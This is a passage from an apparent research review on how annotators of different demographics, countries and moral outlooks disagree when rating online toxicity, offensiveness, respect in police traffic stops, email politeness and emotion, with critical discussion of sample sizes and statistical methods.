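- **Amplified harm:** outgroup annotators see harm in a post that ingroup annotators consider benign.

The terms "amplified harm" and "missed harm" both treat the ingroup's judgement as correct. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people, but missed harm was more common for posts about Asians. The two were closer in frequency for posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims.

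Much of the 27.5% could be noise, because panels of three are unreliable. Suppose everyone agreed on which posts were toxic, 40% of posts were, and each annotator mislabelled one post in five at random. Krippendorff's alpha would then be about 0.35, within the range of 0.30 to 0.47 that Suvarna and colleagues report across target groups. Two panels of three would still reach opposite majority verdicts on about 19% of posts.

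The direction of the disagreement is better evidence. If ingroup and outgroup annotators held the same views, chance would produce about as much missed harm as amplified harm. The imbalances therefore suggest that the two sides really differed, though perhaps only because of who was on the panels. The published percentages suggest that each ingroup had only about 30 people. For example, 3.1% of Black ingroup annotators were not religious, which is one person in 32. The significance test compared individual ratings without accounting for the same people rating many posts, so it probably overstates how far the result applies to Black or Jewish Americans in general.

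### Gender, age and religion

Women and men gave similar ratings in the two studies that compared them most directly. Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference in their odds of calling a comment toxic, although men's odds of labelling a comment as a threat were 1.16 times women's. In POPQUORN, women's ratings were 0.02 points lower than men's. This result is more informative than the results for race because both groups were large. Even when each annotator is given a separate baseline, the data rule out an average difference of much more than 0.15 points.

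Other datasets do show gender differences. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which women gave Wikipedia comments lower toxicity ratings than men did. In ModelCitizens, women rated posts about women as less toxic than outgroup annotators did. In DICES, the effect of gender depended on ethnicity.

The results on age conflict more directly. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, the odds of calling a comment toxic were about 1.23 times as high for participants aged 18 to 34 as for those aged 35 to 44, while people over 44 did not differ from that middle group. Younger annotators were also stricter in DICES, where Homan and colleagues estimated a drop of about 35% with each older generation. In POPQUORN, by contrast, people over 60 rated comments as most offensive, though this difference also lost significance in the reanalysis. POPQUORN does partly match the other studies, because people aged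 18 to 24 rated comments as more offensive than people aged 25 to 39 did.

Maurer and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Older annotators in POPQUORN reacted more strongly to slurs and other hateful words, so they could seem stricter in a dataset full of crude language and more lenient in one with subtler hostility. In another dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. The average effect of age would then depend on the mix of conservatives and liberals among the annotators.

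The largest difference in Kumar and colleagues' survey was between people who considered religion very important and people who considered it unimportant. The first group had 1.84 times the odds of calling a comment toxic that the second had. Parents had 1.33 times the odds of non-parents, and people with an advanced degree had 1.37 times the odds of those who had only finished high school. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been a target of toxic content as for those who had not, but only 0.78 times as high for people who had seen others targeted as for those who had not. Participants answered the questions about these experiences after rating the comments, however, so the comments may have influenced their answers.

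### The results side by side

The table shows whether each group was stricter or more lenient than its comparison group. For ModelCitizens, it covers only posts about the group itself.

| Study | Black annotators | LGBTQ annotators | Women | Older annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | All minorities combined: slightly stricter | Stricter | No clear difference | More lenient than under-35s |
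| Goyal and colleagues | No clear difference | Very slightly stricter | Not compared | Not compared |
| Pei and Jurgens | Stricter, but uncertain | Not compared | No clear difference | Over-60s stricter, but uncertain |
| Homan and colleagues | No clear difference | Not compared | Depends on ethnicity | More lenient |
| Suvarna and colleagues | More lenient | More lenient | More lenient | Not compared |

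The findings conflict most sharply on LGBTQ annotators, who were stricter than others in two studies and more lenient in ModelCitizens. The studies differed in their texts, questions, annotators and year.

### Choice of texts

Part of the contradiction may come from comparing different kinds of posts. ModelCitizens counted LGBTQ annotators as the ingroup only for posts about LGBTQ people, while Goyal and colleagues averaged ratings over all 25,500 comments, a third of which mentioned neither group. A person could be stricter than average about online abuse in general but more relaxed about remarks on their own group.

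Some of Goyal and colleagues' results also suggest that outsiders are more likely to see toxicity in disputed comments, as in ModelCitizens. On comments where the control and LGBTQ pools disagreed widely, the control pool rated 6.6% as toxic overall and the LGBTQ pool rated 5.3%. For the control and African American pools, the figures were 7.2% and 4.5%. The individual ratings are public, so a better test could compare the pools only on the 8,500 comments about each group.

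The posts in ModelCitizens are also unusual because a language model wrote them. GPT-4o chose them from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. Examples include "All asians love kung fu movies" and "lesbian is a sexual identity, not a sexual behavior". No real person posted these statements, so annotators couldn't use the speaker's identity to interpret them. That makes the dataset a poor test of how people judge reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way.

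Suvarna and colleagues tested the effect of context by having GPT-4o write a hostile and a harmless conversation around each post. They kept 4,302 versions that reviewers found realistic. With a conversation added, ingroup and outgroup annotators disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people but more about posts on the other six groups. Real threads might have different effects from these machine-written ones.

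### Wording of the question

ModelCitizens asked all annotators how harmful a post was to the target group. Ingroup annotators could answer from their own reactions, while outgroup annotators had to guess how its members would feel. Amplified harm may therefore mean that outgroup annotators overestimated the group's reaction, even if they were not offended themselves. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become especially sensitive about some of these groups. POPQUORN instead asked annotators how offensive they would find the comment if they read it on Reddit.

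The cleanest test would give the same people the same posts with two versions of the question, but none of these studies did that. Goyal and colleagues' study comes closest, because each pool applied five labels to the same comments. African American annotators were stricter than the control pool about threats but more lenient about insults, so two studies that each asked about only one of these would have reached opposite conclusions.

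The broad label "toxic" can also hide disagreement about why a comment is toxic. Kumar and colleagues asked participants who found a comment toxic to say whether it was an insult, a threat, profanity, sexual harassment or an attack on someone's identity. When all five participants called a comment toxic, they all chose the same set of reasons only 0.4% of the time.

### Recruitment and year

Screening may help explain why the LGBTQ difference was so small in Goyal and colleagues' study and much larger in Kumar and colleagues' survey. Candidates for Goyal and colleagues' pools answered 50 practice questions, with an explanation for each wrong answer. They had to score at least 75%, and the contractor chose the most accurate candidates. This would favour people who already agreed with the official definition or quickly learned it, and could remove some of the differences the study was meant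 to measure. However, the practice questions left out ambiguous examples about African American and LGBTQ people.

Kumar and colleagues required only that annotators have a good record on Mechanical Turk and pass two checks for attention and effort. They also sampled contested comments, which gave annotators more to disagree about. Goyal and colleagues limited their annotators' exposure to toxic comments, so most of their sample was mild.

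The ingroup annotators in ModelCitizens were not typical of their groups. Of the women, 93% were Christian and 43% were Black, and 90% of the Jewish annotators were men. But religion probably doesn't explain why women were more lenient than outsiders about posts on women. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, people who cared more about religion were stricter, so a mostly Christian group of women would likely rate posts as more toxic. However, Christian annotators may not consider religion important, and the demographic table covers only ingroup annotators.

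The difference in year is the hardest explanation to test. Kumar and colleagues collected their comments between December 2019 and August 2020, and ModelCitizens appeared in 2025. American attitudes to these groups may have changed over that time, but the two studies also used different texts, questions and annotators. Separating these effects would require asking similar people about the same posts several years apart.

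### How large are the differences?

The DICES data can be used to compare differences between groups with differences between texts and between individuals. In Homan and colleagues' model without demographics, the standard deviation is 0.89 between conversations and 0.85 between annotators, after converting the estimates back from odds ratios. Ratings therefore varied almost as much between annotators as between conversations.

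On the same scale, the average difference was 0.22 between women and men and 0.13 between Black and White annotators. A typical difference between two conversations was several times larger than either. South Asian annotators were again an exception, differing from White annotators by 1.12, which is more than the standard deviation between conversations. This figure may include the difference between India and the United States.

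In POPQUORN, ratings also varied more between individuals than between racial groups. The standard errors in the reanalysis imply that annotators' average ratings had a standard deviation of more than half a point. The gap between Black and White annotators was about half that standard deviation, so many White annotators must have been stricter than the typical Black annotator.

Maurer and colleagues also tested annotators' traits alongside more than 100 text features and combinations of the two. Seven effects stood out in POPQUORN. Five were text features, such as the proportion of hateful words, and two combined a text feature with an annotator trait. No trait stood out by itself in POPQUORN or Measuring Hate Speech. Their method shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could miss modest group differences.

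In samples from Kumar and colleagues' data, the only annotator characteristics that mattered consistently were whether a person was happy to see the comment and whether they wanted it removed. These answers are so close to a toxicity rating that including them leaves little for age or sexual orientation to explain, so the result does not disprove the difference Kumar and colleagues found for LGBTQ annotators.

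A person's job may also affect their judgement. Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority verdict of the annotators in DICES-350 with labels from Google's safety experts, who help write the rules for such ratings. The two differed on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of those, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe.

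## Do people in different countries draw the line in the same place?

People in different countries differ on average in how offensive they find the same comments, and they disagree sharply on a few topics. But individuals within a country differ from one another far more than the country averages do, and people in all the countries tested largely agree about the worst harms.

### Twenty-one countries, one set of comments

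Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries through one online panel. They set quotas for gender and age and accepted only people who rated their own English as highly proficient. Each person rated 35 comments and five harmless test comments from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). The team dropped anyone who found a test comment offensive, which may have removed some unusually strict people.

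The 4,554 comments came from Jigsaw's public toxicity datasets. Half had probably divided earlier annotators, 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% expressed a moral sentiment. Ordinary comments would probably have caused less disagreement.

The same team released the ratings as a dataset, described in *D3CODE* (2024). The table shows how much people within each region agreed (on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha) and how often they answered "I do not understand this message".

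| Region | Countries | Agreement within region | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab countries | Egypt, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 0.13 | 3% |
| Indian cultural sphere | India, Singapore | 0.10 | 4% |
| Latin America | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 0.13 | 3% |
| North America | Canada, United States | 0.14 | 6% |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 0.12 | 6% |
| Chinese cultural sphere | China, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam | 0.09 | 2% |
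| Sub-Saharan Africa | Ghana, Nigeria | 0.14 | 2% |
| Western Europe | Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 0.14 | 6% |

People in the Arab countries gave the highest ratings, averaging 1.19, followed by Latin Americans at 1.13. The Chinese cultural sphere and Oceania both averaged 0.80, the lowest. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and regional differences remained after adjustments for age, gender or social status. But the widest gap between regional averages, 0.39 points, was much smaller than the standard deviation of ratings within a single region, which ranged from 1.2 to 1.5.

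Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Countries in the same region therefore differed more from each other than the regions did. China's average rating was below 0.6, the lowest of any country. Davani and colleagues suspect that this reflects either Chinese norms about language or an unusual sample, since more than two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50. The regional differences remained when they left China out.

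Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and "strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language" meant to insult. The other half used their own understanding. The *F* statistic for regional differences, which compares variation between regions with variation within them, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it. The definition may have brought regions slightly closer together, but it did not remove the differences. It was unlikely to, because people still had to decide what counts as impolite or rude.

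Comments about social groups divided the regions most. One of the sharpest splits was over a comment that blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes and students. Most annotators from the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, but most from the other four regions did not. This split follows no familiar cultural boundary and may be partly chance. According to Maurer and colleagues, the dataset has about 32 usable ratings per comment, or roughly four per region. If a coin toss decided each region's majority, 27% of comments would split the regions four to four.

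### Moral concern as an explanation

Davani and colleagues suspected that people judge offensiveness partly by their moral values. After the rating task, participants filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". It measures six concerns on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Care:** avoiding emotional and physical harm to others
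- **Equality:** equal treatment and equal outcomes
- **Proportionality:** rewards that match people's contributions
- **Authority:** deference to legitimate authorities and traditions
- **Loyalty:** cooperation with one's own group against others
- **Purity:** avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination

They then used mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. Suppose people in region A find comments more offensive than people in region B, and also score higher on care. The researcher compares people from the two regions who have the same care score. If the gap in ratings is smaller among them, concern for care accounts for, or "mediates", part of the regional difference, and any remaining gap needs another explanation.

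All six concerns varied between regions, but only care (estimated effect −0.034) and purity (−0.007) mediated the differences in ratings. A single estimate for eight regions is hard to interpret, but both effects look small beside the 0.39-point gap between the strictest and most lenient regions.

Mediation analysis also cannot prove that moral concern causes stricter ratings. Some people habitually choose high numbers on any scale, which would raise both their moral scores and their offensiveness ratings. This habit could matter here because the people who agreed most with all six sets of moral statements came mainly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. However, it would probably have made all six concerns look like mediators, and only two did.

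A further test separated national from individual values. For person *i* in country *c*,

care*ᵢ* = care*_c* + (care*ᵢ* − care*_c*)

where care*_c* is the national average and the term in brackets is how far the person departs from it. Someone one point above the national average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity the figure was 0.05. Both results were statistically significant, while the effects of the national averages were not.

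Davani and colleagues show that moral differences within countries matter, but not that differences between countries matter less. They conclude that individual moral concerns matter more than national ones, and Xu and Jurgens report in their survey that moral values influence these judgements more than geography or culture does. In the Davani study, however, the estimated effect of a country's average care score was 0.27, nearly twice the individual effect. It missed significance (p = 0.087) at least partly because 21 countries provide much less information than 4,309 people.

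These moral concerns also don't explain most of the variation between individuals. The 39.5% share implies that people's general strictness had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points, while a one-point difference in care is associated with a difference of only 0.14 points. D3CODE sorted participants into six clusters by moral profile, and agreement within clusters ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. People with similar moral values agreed with each other little more than people from the same region did.

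### The same posts, labelled country by country

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 English posts as hate speech or not. They took 980 posts from a largely American dataset and collected 150 from each of the other four countries. Five annotators from each country labelled every post, and the majority label became that country's label. The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of posts.

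For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) had 300 memes translated from English into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five native speakers in each of Germany, Mexico, India, China and the United States judged each meme in their own language. All five countries agreed on 44% of the memes.

Small panels can disagree by chance, so both teams also drew random panels that mixed annotators from all countries and measured how often two such panels agreed.

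| | Lee and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixed panels | 81% | 79% |
| Average pair of countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Closest pair | UK and Australia, 83.7% | US and Germany, 78% |
| Furthest pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | US and India, 67% |

Sorting annotators by country lowered agreement by only 2 to 5 percentage points on average. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the mixed panels already contain some cultural disagreement. For the pairs furthest apart, agreement fell by 7 and 12 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

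Recruitment might explain part of the differences between countries in the English study. Lee and colleagues hired Singaporeans through one platform, Americans through another and everyone else through a third. About 60% of the Singaporeans were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans. The instructions also told annotators to consider how people of their nationality would see a post, so the labels may partly reflect annotators' ideas about their compatriots.

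Agreement was lower between countries that were further apart culturally, as measured by an index of national norms (a correlation of −0.66). But the four largest distances all involved Singapore, so the correlation may be due more to the Singaporean sample than to culture in general.

Together, the two international studies also show that a country has no fixed level of strictness. Chinese participants gave English comments the lowest offensiveness ratings of all 21 countries. When Bui and colleagues asked about memes in Mandarin, the Chinese annotators were the strictest of the five groups and labelled 63% as hate speech, while the Americans were the most lenient, at 51%. The studies differed in language, material, question and participants, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal. A platform that set a different threshold for China based on either study could easily get it wrong.

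Newer datasets in other languages often have too few annotators to settle such questions. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset on the moral content of hate speech, had two annotators for Portuguese. Its annotators overall were more liberal, richer and better educated than their national averages. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. Agreement within a language averaged 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha, and ranged from 0.36 to 0.65. Even people who share a language, then, often disagree about which tweets are hateful or offensive.

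### Missed references, misread intent and different norms

Readers in two countries can label the same post differently because one group misses a reference, because they interpret the speaker's intent differently, or because they understand the post equally well but hold different norms. Researchers often call all three "cultural difference".

One meme in the study by Bui and colleagues had the caption "just in time for new year in cologne". Only the German annotators considered it hate speech. The events of New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half for sexual offences, and a fierce argument about refugees. A reader who doesn't know this would see no reason to object to the meme. Similarly, annotators from every country except South Africa labelled as hateful a joke that depends on knowing about Harlem, a historically Black neighbourhood in New York.

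Annotators often recognise that they lack knowledge. In the English study, Australians chose "I don't know" for about 14% of their labels on South African posts, and South Africans for about 4%. But people don't always admit confusion. In D3CODE, people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment more often than people elsewhere, even though the comments were in English and most of these countries are English-speaking. Perhaps participants elsewhere were more reluctant to say so. D3CODE removed the "I do not understand" answers before comparing regions, but guesses by people who misunderstood a comment would remain and could look like a difference in norms.

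Translation can cause similar problems. The Indonesian annotators for *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of test cases for hate speech detectors in Southeast Asian languages, reported that certain insults do not translate. Some word-for-word translations from English sounded too long or too formal, and annotators from two Indonesian cities disagreed about how formal some words were.

People in different countries disagree about a post's intent mostly when it might be sarcastic. Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts on which countries disagreed and judged sarcasm to be the most common reason. One example, "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?", could be mocking gay people or making a harmless joke about greetings cards. Davani and colleagues cite earlier research in which Indian linguists and American annotators disagreed about what was sarcastic.

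The next most common reason was "personal bias" on divisive topics. This label may be inaccurate because two of the researchers assigned the reasons without asking the annotators. They inferred bias when a post concerned a contentious subject such as politics or Covid-19. Annotators in different countries might disagree about such a post because their norms differ, or because those from elsewhere don't know the dispute.

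Bui and colleagues recruited seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why annotators in the two countries had labelled certain memes differently. Of the explanations, 53.6% concerned sensitivity about minorities and social norms. Another 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that do not exist in one of the countries, so they were mainly about missing knowledge. Ambiguity or individual preference accounted for 10.3%, and language errors for 5.2%.

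The last figure is probably too low. India and the United States disagreed on 33% of the memes, but random mixed panels also disagreed on 21%. Much of the disagreement could therefore have come from individual differences, but people asked to explain a gap between two cultures tend to find a cultural reason.

The clearest sign that norms differ between countries comes from memes about transgender people. These had the lowest average agreement between countries, at 61%, and China and the United States agreed on only 42% of them. But only three of the study's 45 image templates were about this topic, so a few images could have had a large influence on the results.

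A moderation team needs different remedies for these causes. A note about Cologne helps a reader who missed the reference, and the rest of a conversation may show whether a remark was sarcastic. Neither helps when two readers understand a post the same way but disagree about whether it is acceptable.

### Which harms do countries agree on?

Describing a harm in plain words avoids most problems with references and intent. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) used such descriptions to survey 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam, in each country's main language. The survey covered 66 kinds of harm. One scenario was a post saying that people from a certain country are insects. For each harm, participants said how much they would fine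 the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it at once.

Countries agreed most about which harms were the most and least severe. Harms to vulnerable groups, such as child abuse, ranked as the most severe category in six of the eight countries. In Egypt, mass-scale harms such as terrorism ranked higher, and in Vietnam, financial harms did. Spam and abuse of the platform ranked last in all eight. The correlation between any two countries' full rankings was between 0.63 and 0.89, so the overall order was broadly similar.

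In the middle of the list, countries differed much more:

- Sexually explicit language varied by 43 places out of 66 between the countries that ranked it highest and lowest. Egyptians took sexual content in general more seriously than people elsewhere did.
- Harassment ranked relatively high in Turkey and relatively low in Egypt.
- Marijuana sales ranked relatively high in Vietnam and Indonesia, and low in Brazil and the United States.

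Countries disagreed even on where to rank the sexualisation of minors. Its position varied by 45 places, the joint widest gap in the survey, with Vietnam and Indonesia ranking it lower than other countries did.

Some of the disagreement over harms in the middle of the list may come from the ranking itself. Participants' fines and spending rose exponentially towards the top of the list, which left the middle harms close together. Each harm had only about 100 ratings per country, so small random differences could move a middling harm by many places while barely affecting the worst ones. Such differences are less likely to explain a gap of over 40 places.

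Jiang and colleagues identify five groups of similar countries and suggest that platforms could adapt moderation to each group. But the groups are not sharply separated. The United States and the Philippines are in different groups, yet their rankings are more similar (a correlation of 0.84) than those of Vietnam and Indonesia (0.81), which are in the same group.

Research on the hate people write, rather than how they judge it, also finds a mix of local and shared features. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compares posts from three language communities in Singapore within a single year. The communities differed most in which groups they attacked, less in how they presented those groups as a threat, and least in the moral language they used. Language models labelled the posts. Two of them produced the same pattern, but both may have imposed a familiar moral vocabulary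 on all three languages. If the pattern is real, a classifier trained in one language could recognise the form of an attack in another but miss whom it targets.

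## Do groups also differ over respect, politeness and acceptable emotion?

Groups differ in how respectful or polite they find the same exchange, but few studies have measured this, and the main study of respect had only 27 annotators. There is also good evidence that people perceive different emotions in the same text, but researchers have measured whether groups disagree about when an emotion is inappropriate far less than they have measured disagreement over toxicity.

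### Respect in Los Angeles traffic stops

*The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) uses body-camera footage of about 1,000 stops by Los Angeles police from September 2021 to September 2022. For some of these stops, annotators from three groups rated the respect shown by the officer and by the driver from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful) and explained their ratings in writing. They produced 1,362 annotations.

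| Group | Background | Annotators | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated | Experience in law enforcement | 5 | 300 |
| Justice-system-impacted | A history of arrest or incarceration | 2 | 190 |
| Non-affiliated | Neither | 20 | 872 |

The team fitted mixed-effects models with a term for each annotator and controlled for the officer's and driver's perceived characteristics, including race, age and accent. Annotators' age, gender and race did not significantly predict the ratings. Only their group did, with coefficients of 0.541 for officers and 0.501 for drivers.

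The paper's appendix shows which group gave the higher ratings, which these two coefficients don't. It compares each of the other groups with the non-affiliated residents. The table gives the difference in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Who was rated | Police-affiliated annotators | Justice-system-impacted annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | +0.526 (0.141 to 0.911) | +0.553 (0.206 to 0.900) |
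| Drivers | +0.837 (0.203 to 1.470) | +0.174 (−0.457 to 0.805) |

Each of the two main coefficients is close to the average of the two differences in its row. The 0.501 for drivers therefore combines a large difference for police-affiliated annotators with a difference for justice-system-impacted annotators that may be zero.

Former police officers and people with an arrest record both rated officers as more respectful than non-affiliated residents did, and the former officers also gave drivers higher ratings. One might have expected the former officers to be harder on drivers and people with an arrest record to be harder on the police. Perhaps people with first-hand experience of such encounters compare them with worse ones. The setting may also have affected the ratings, because all the annotators worked at police headquarters for security reasons. People with an arrest record who accept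 a job there may think better of the police than others with a similar history, or feel less free to criticise them.

The result for justice-system-impacted annotators comes from two people, so it could reflect their personalities. Its interval is narrow only because the model estimated that strictness barely varies among annotators from the same background, with a standard deviation of at most a quarter of a point. If the standard deviation were half a point, still less than in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, a comparison of two people with 20 would have a standard error of about 0.37, and the gap of 0.553 would no longer be significant. The gap of 0.526 for the five police-affiliated annotators would barely remain significant.

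The statistical adjustments also more than doubled the estimated gap between the two groups. Police-affiliated annotators gave drivers 3.97 on average and non-affiliated annotators gave them 3.65, a gap of 0.32, but the model estimated 0.837 after adjusting for age, gender and race. Such adjustments are unreliable when one group has only five members. With 27 annotators in total, the study could have detected only large differences by race, gender or age, so it can't rule out smaller ones.

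Some features of the stops mattered more than the annotator's group. Officers who seemed to have a foreign accent received ratings 1.36 points lower than other officers. This gap might reflect prejudice about accents, the behaviour of a few officers, or conversations that went badly because of misunderstandings.

### Models of perceived respect

Golazizian and colleagues also trained a language model to predict each annotator's rating and reasons. They first made a checklist of what people mean by respect, using interviews, police training materials, earlier research and a survey of more than 2,000 Los Angeles residents. It covers emotions such as warmth or unnecessary anger, professional conduct such as greetings or abrupt commands, and communication such as telling drivers when they are free to leave. A second language model used the checklist to compare the predicted reasons with the annotators'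 own.

The written reasons appear to match the ratings. When the team removed any mention of the score and asked language models to guess it from the reasons alone, the models were exactly right about 60% of the time and usually close otherwise.

The model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, received a transcript along with the annotator's group, age, race and gender. After it was trained on the annotations, its predicted ratings of officers differed from the actual ratings by an average of 0.35 points for justice-system-impacted annotators, 0.57 for non-affiliated annotators and 0.74 for police-affiliated ones. Further training on pairs of good and bad explanations slightly improved how well its reasons matched the annotators', from 65.3% to 67.4% for officers and from 68.1% to 69.9% for drivers, where 100% is a perfect match.

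The model did best on the group with only two members, which is weak evidence that it learned a group's view of respect. No conversation was in both the training set and the test set, but the same annotators were, so the model could have learned two people's habits. Their ratings of officers also varied less than those of the police-affiliated annotators, which made them easier to predict. The test set was a tenth of the data, so it probably contained only about 19 of the pair's annotations. The model also worked from transcripts, which leave out the tone of voice and facial expressions that often make a remark respectful or rude.

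### Politeness in workplace emails

The evidence on politeness comes from many more people. For another part of POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens asked 506 Americans to imagine receiving an email from a colleague and rate its politeness from 1 to 5. Of the 3,718 emails, 1,372 came from the archives of Enron, an energy company, and the rest were versions that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite. The raters agreed more about the politeness of these emails (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43) than a separate group did about the offensiveness of the Reddit comments (0.29).

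| Annotators | Compared with | Difference in politeness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.04 |
| Black | Asian | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | +0.06 |
| Hispanic | Asian | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Aged 25 or over | Aged 18 to 24 | +0.08 to +0.31, depending on age |
| College degree | High school only | −0.15 |
| Graduate degree | High school only | −0.14 |

All these differences are small compared with the effect of rewriting an email, which raised its average rating from 2.8 to 3.6. They are also less certain than they look, because the regression again had no separate baseline for each annotator. If adding one made the standard errors four times as large, as it did for a racial gap in Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis of the offensiveness ratings, the gap between Black and Asian annotators could easily be due to chance. The largest age gaps and the gap for people with a college degree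 would probably still be too large to attribute to chance.

Black annotators rated emails as more polite and Reddit comments as more offensive than Asian annotators did. Both results could come from a habit of choosing higher numbers, or from a stronger reaction to courtesy and rudeness. By contrast, people aged 25 to 29 rated emails as more polite but comments as less offensive than the youngest annotators did, which fits a more tolerant view of both. A group's average on one scale therefore does not reliably predict its average on the other.

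Pei and Jurgens suggest that education matters because it tends to bring higher social status, and people with higher status may find the same message less polite. They did not measure status directly, so this is a guess.

### Perceiving an emotion and judging it

Readers can disagree about which emotion a post expresses or about whether that emotion is appropriate. Suppose someone writes on a forum, the day after their dog died, that they can't stop crying and don't know how to go on. Two readers may both see grief in the post, but one may find it natural while the other finds it too much for a public forum. Two other readers may agree that anger has no place in a thread of condolences but disagree about whether a particular message is angry. Most studies of emotion in text measure only which emotion a reader perceives.

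Even similar people often disagree about which emotions a text expresses. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), three women in their mid-twenties labelled the emotions in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, and their labels differed substantially. They had grown up and gone to school in different places, but three people are too few to show whether that explains the differences.

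Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared the emotions readers identified in social media posts with those the writers reported. They asked 123 American social media users to label the emotions in their own posts, 729 in total, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer in at least two of these.

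The researchers scored each annotator with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when an annotator misses the author's emotions or reports others. Annotators who shared the author's traits averaged 0.30, and those who did not averaged 0.28. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and both groups usually misread the author. For example, one author introduced a pet dove, added a smiley face, and chose love, excitement and optimism as the emotions, but the wording did not make all three obvious. Language models came somewhat closer to the authors' own labels than either group of annotators.

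The gaps may be wider across languages and cultures. For *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Swahili, labelled the emotion in the same scenarios. A scene with white lanterns, for example, suggests mourning to many people in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive to people elsewhere. The researchers chose scenarios that language models predicted would evoke different emotions in different languages, so the dataset doesn't show how common such differences are. The models were poor at predicting people's answers. On the text scenarios, the best of the 17 tested, an older Google model, matched the native speakers' usual answer about 47% of the time.

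### Emotion in African American English

Misreading an emotion can affect a whole group if a classifier repeats the mistake. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied 875 tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. About half contained many features of African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Three African American annotators who spoke it (the ingroup) and nine annotators who did not (the outgroup) marked whether each of seven emotions was absent, slight or strong.

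Ingroup annotators generally reported more emotion, including more anger, except that outgroup annotators more often reported disgust in tweets with many features of African American English. Across the whole sample, the two groups differed significantly on sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Ingroup annotators also agreed with each other more about anger, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement between two people) of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the outgroup.

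Swearing influenced outgroup annotators more than ingroup annotators. The n-word, which can be a reclaimed slur, had an average effect of 0.29 on outgroup labels and 0.17 on ingroup labels. Dorn and colleagues suggest that outsiders may mistake playful exaggeration for hostility. Their example is "get your lazy behind out of bed", which can be a livelier way of saying "get out of bed".

The researchers then tested several emotion classifiers. For tweets with many features of African American English, they used only the ingroup's labels as the correct answers. SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the non-angry tweets with many of these features, compared with 25% of other non-angry tweets. GPT-4o mini made this mistake less often overall, but it still did so 2.8 times as often for African American English, and it missed joy four times as often. A moderation system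 that treated anger as a warning sign would therefore flag more harmless posts in this variety of English.

The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. For 24% of the tweets with many features of African American English, the "correct" label came from a single ingroup annotator. The team also counted any SpanEmo score of 0.05 or higher as a detected emotion, a very low threshold that produces many false positives. A higher threshold would reduce the 60% but might not close the gap. All the models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

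The models reported too much anger, more likely because they relied heavily on swearing than because they copied outgroup annotators. The better models did agree more closely with outgroup annotators on joy, anger and disgust. But those annotators reported less anger than the ingroup did, so their labels can't by themselves explain the excess.

### When is an emotion out of place?

Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation*, come closer to measuring whether people judge an emotion to be inappropriate. Three annotators judged 2,191 arguments from debate sites, question-and-answer forums and reviews. If they found an argument inappropriate, they chose reasons from a list. One reason was "toxic emotions", which means that the argument appeals to emotion deceptively, or so strongly that readers have no room to think critically about the issue.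 It has two forms:

- **Excessive intensity:** the emotions are "unnecessarily strong for the discussed issue".
- **Emotional deception:** the writer uses emotion as a trick to win, derail or end the discussion, for example by making a threat, asking for pity or attacking the opponent.

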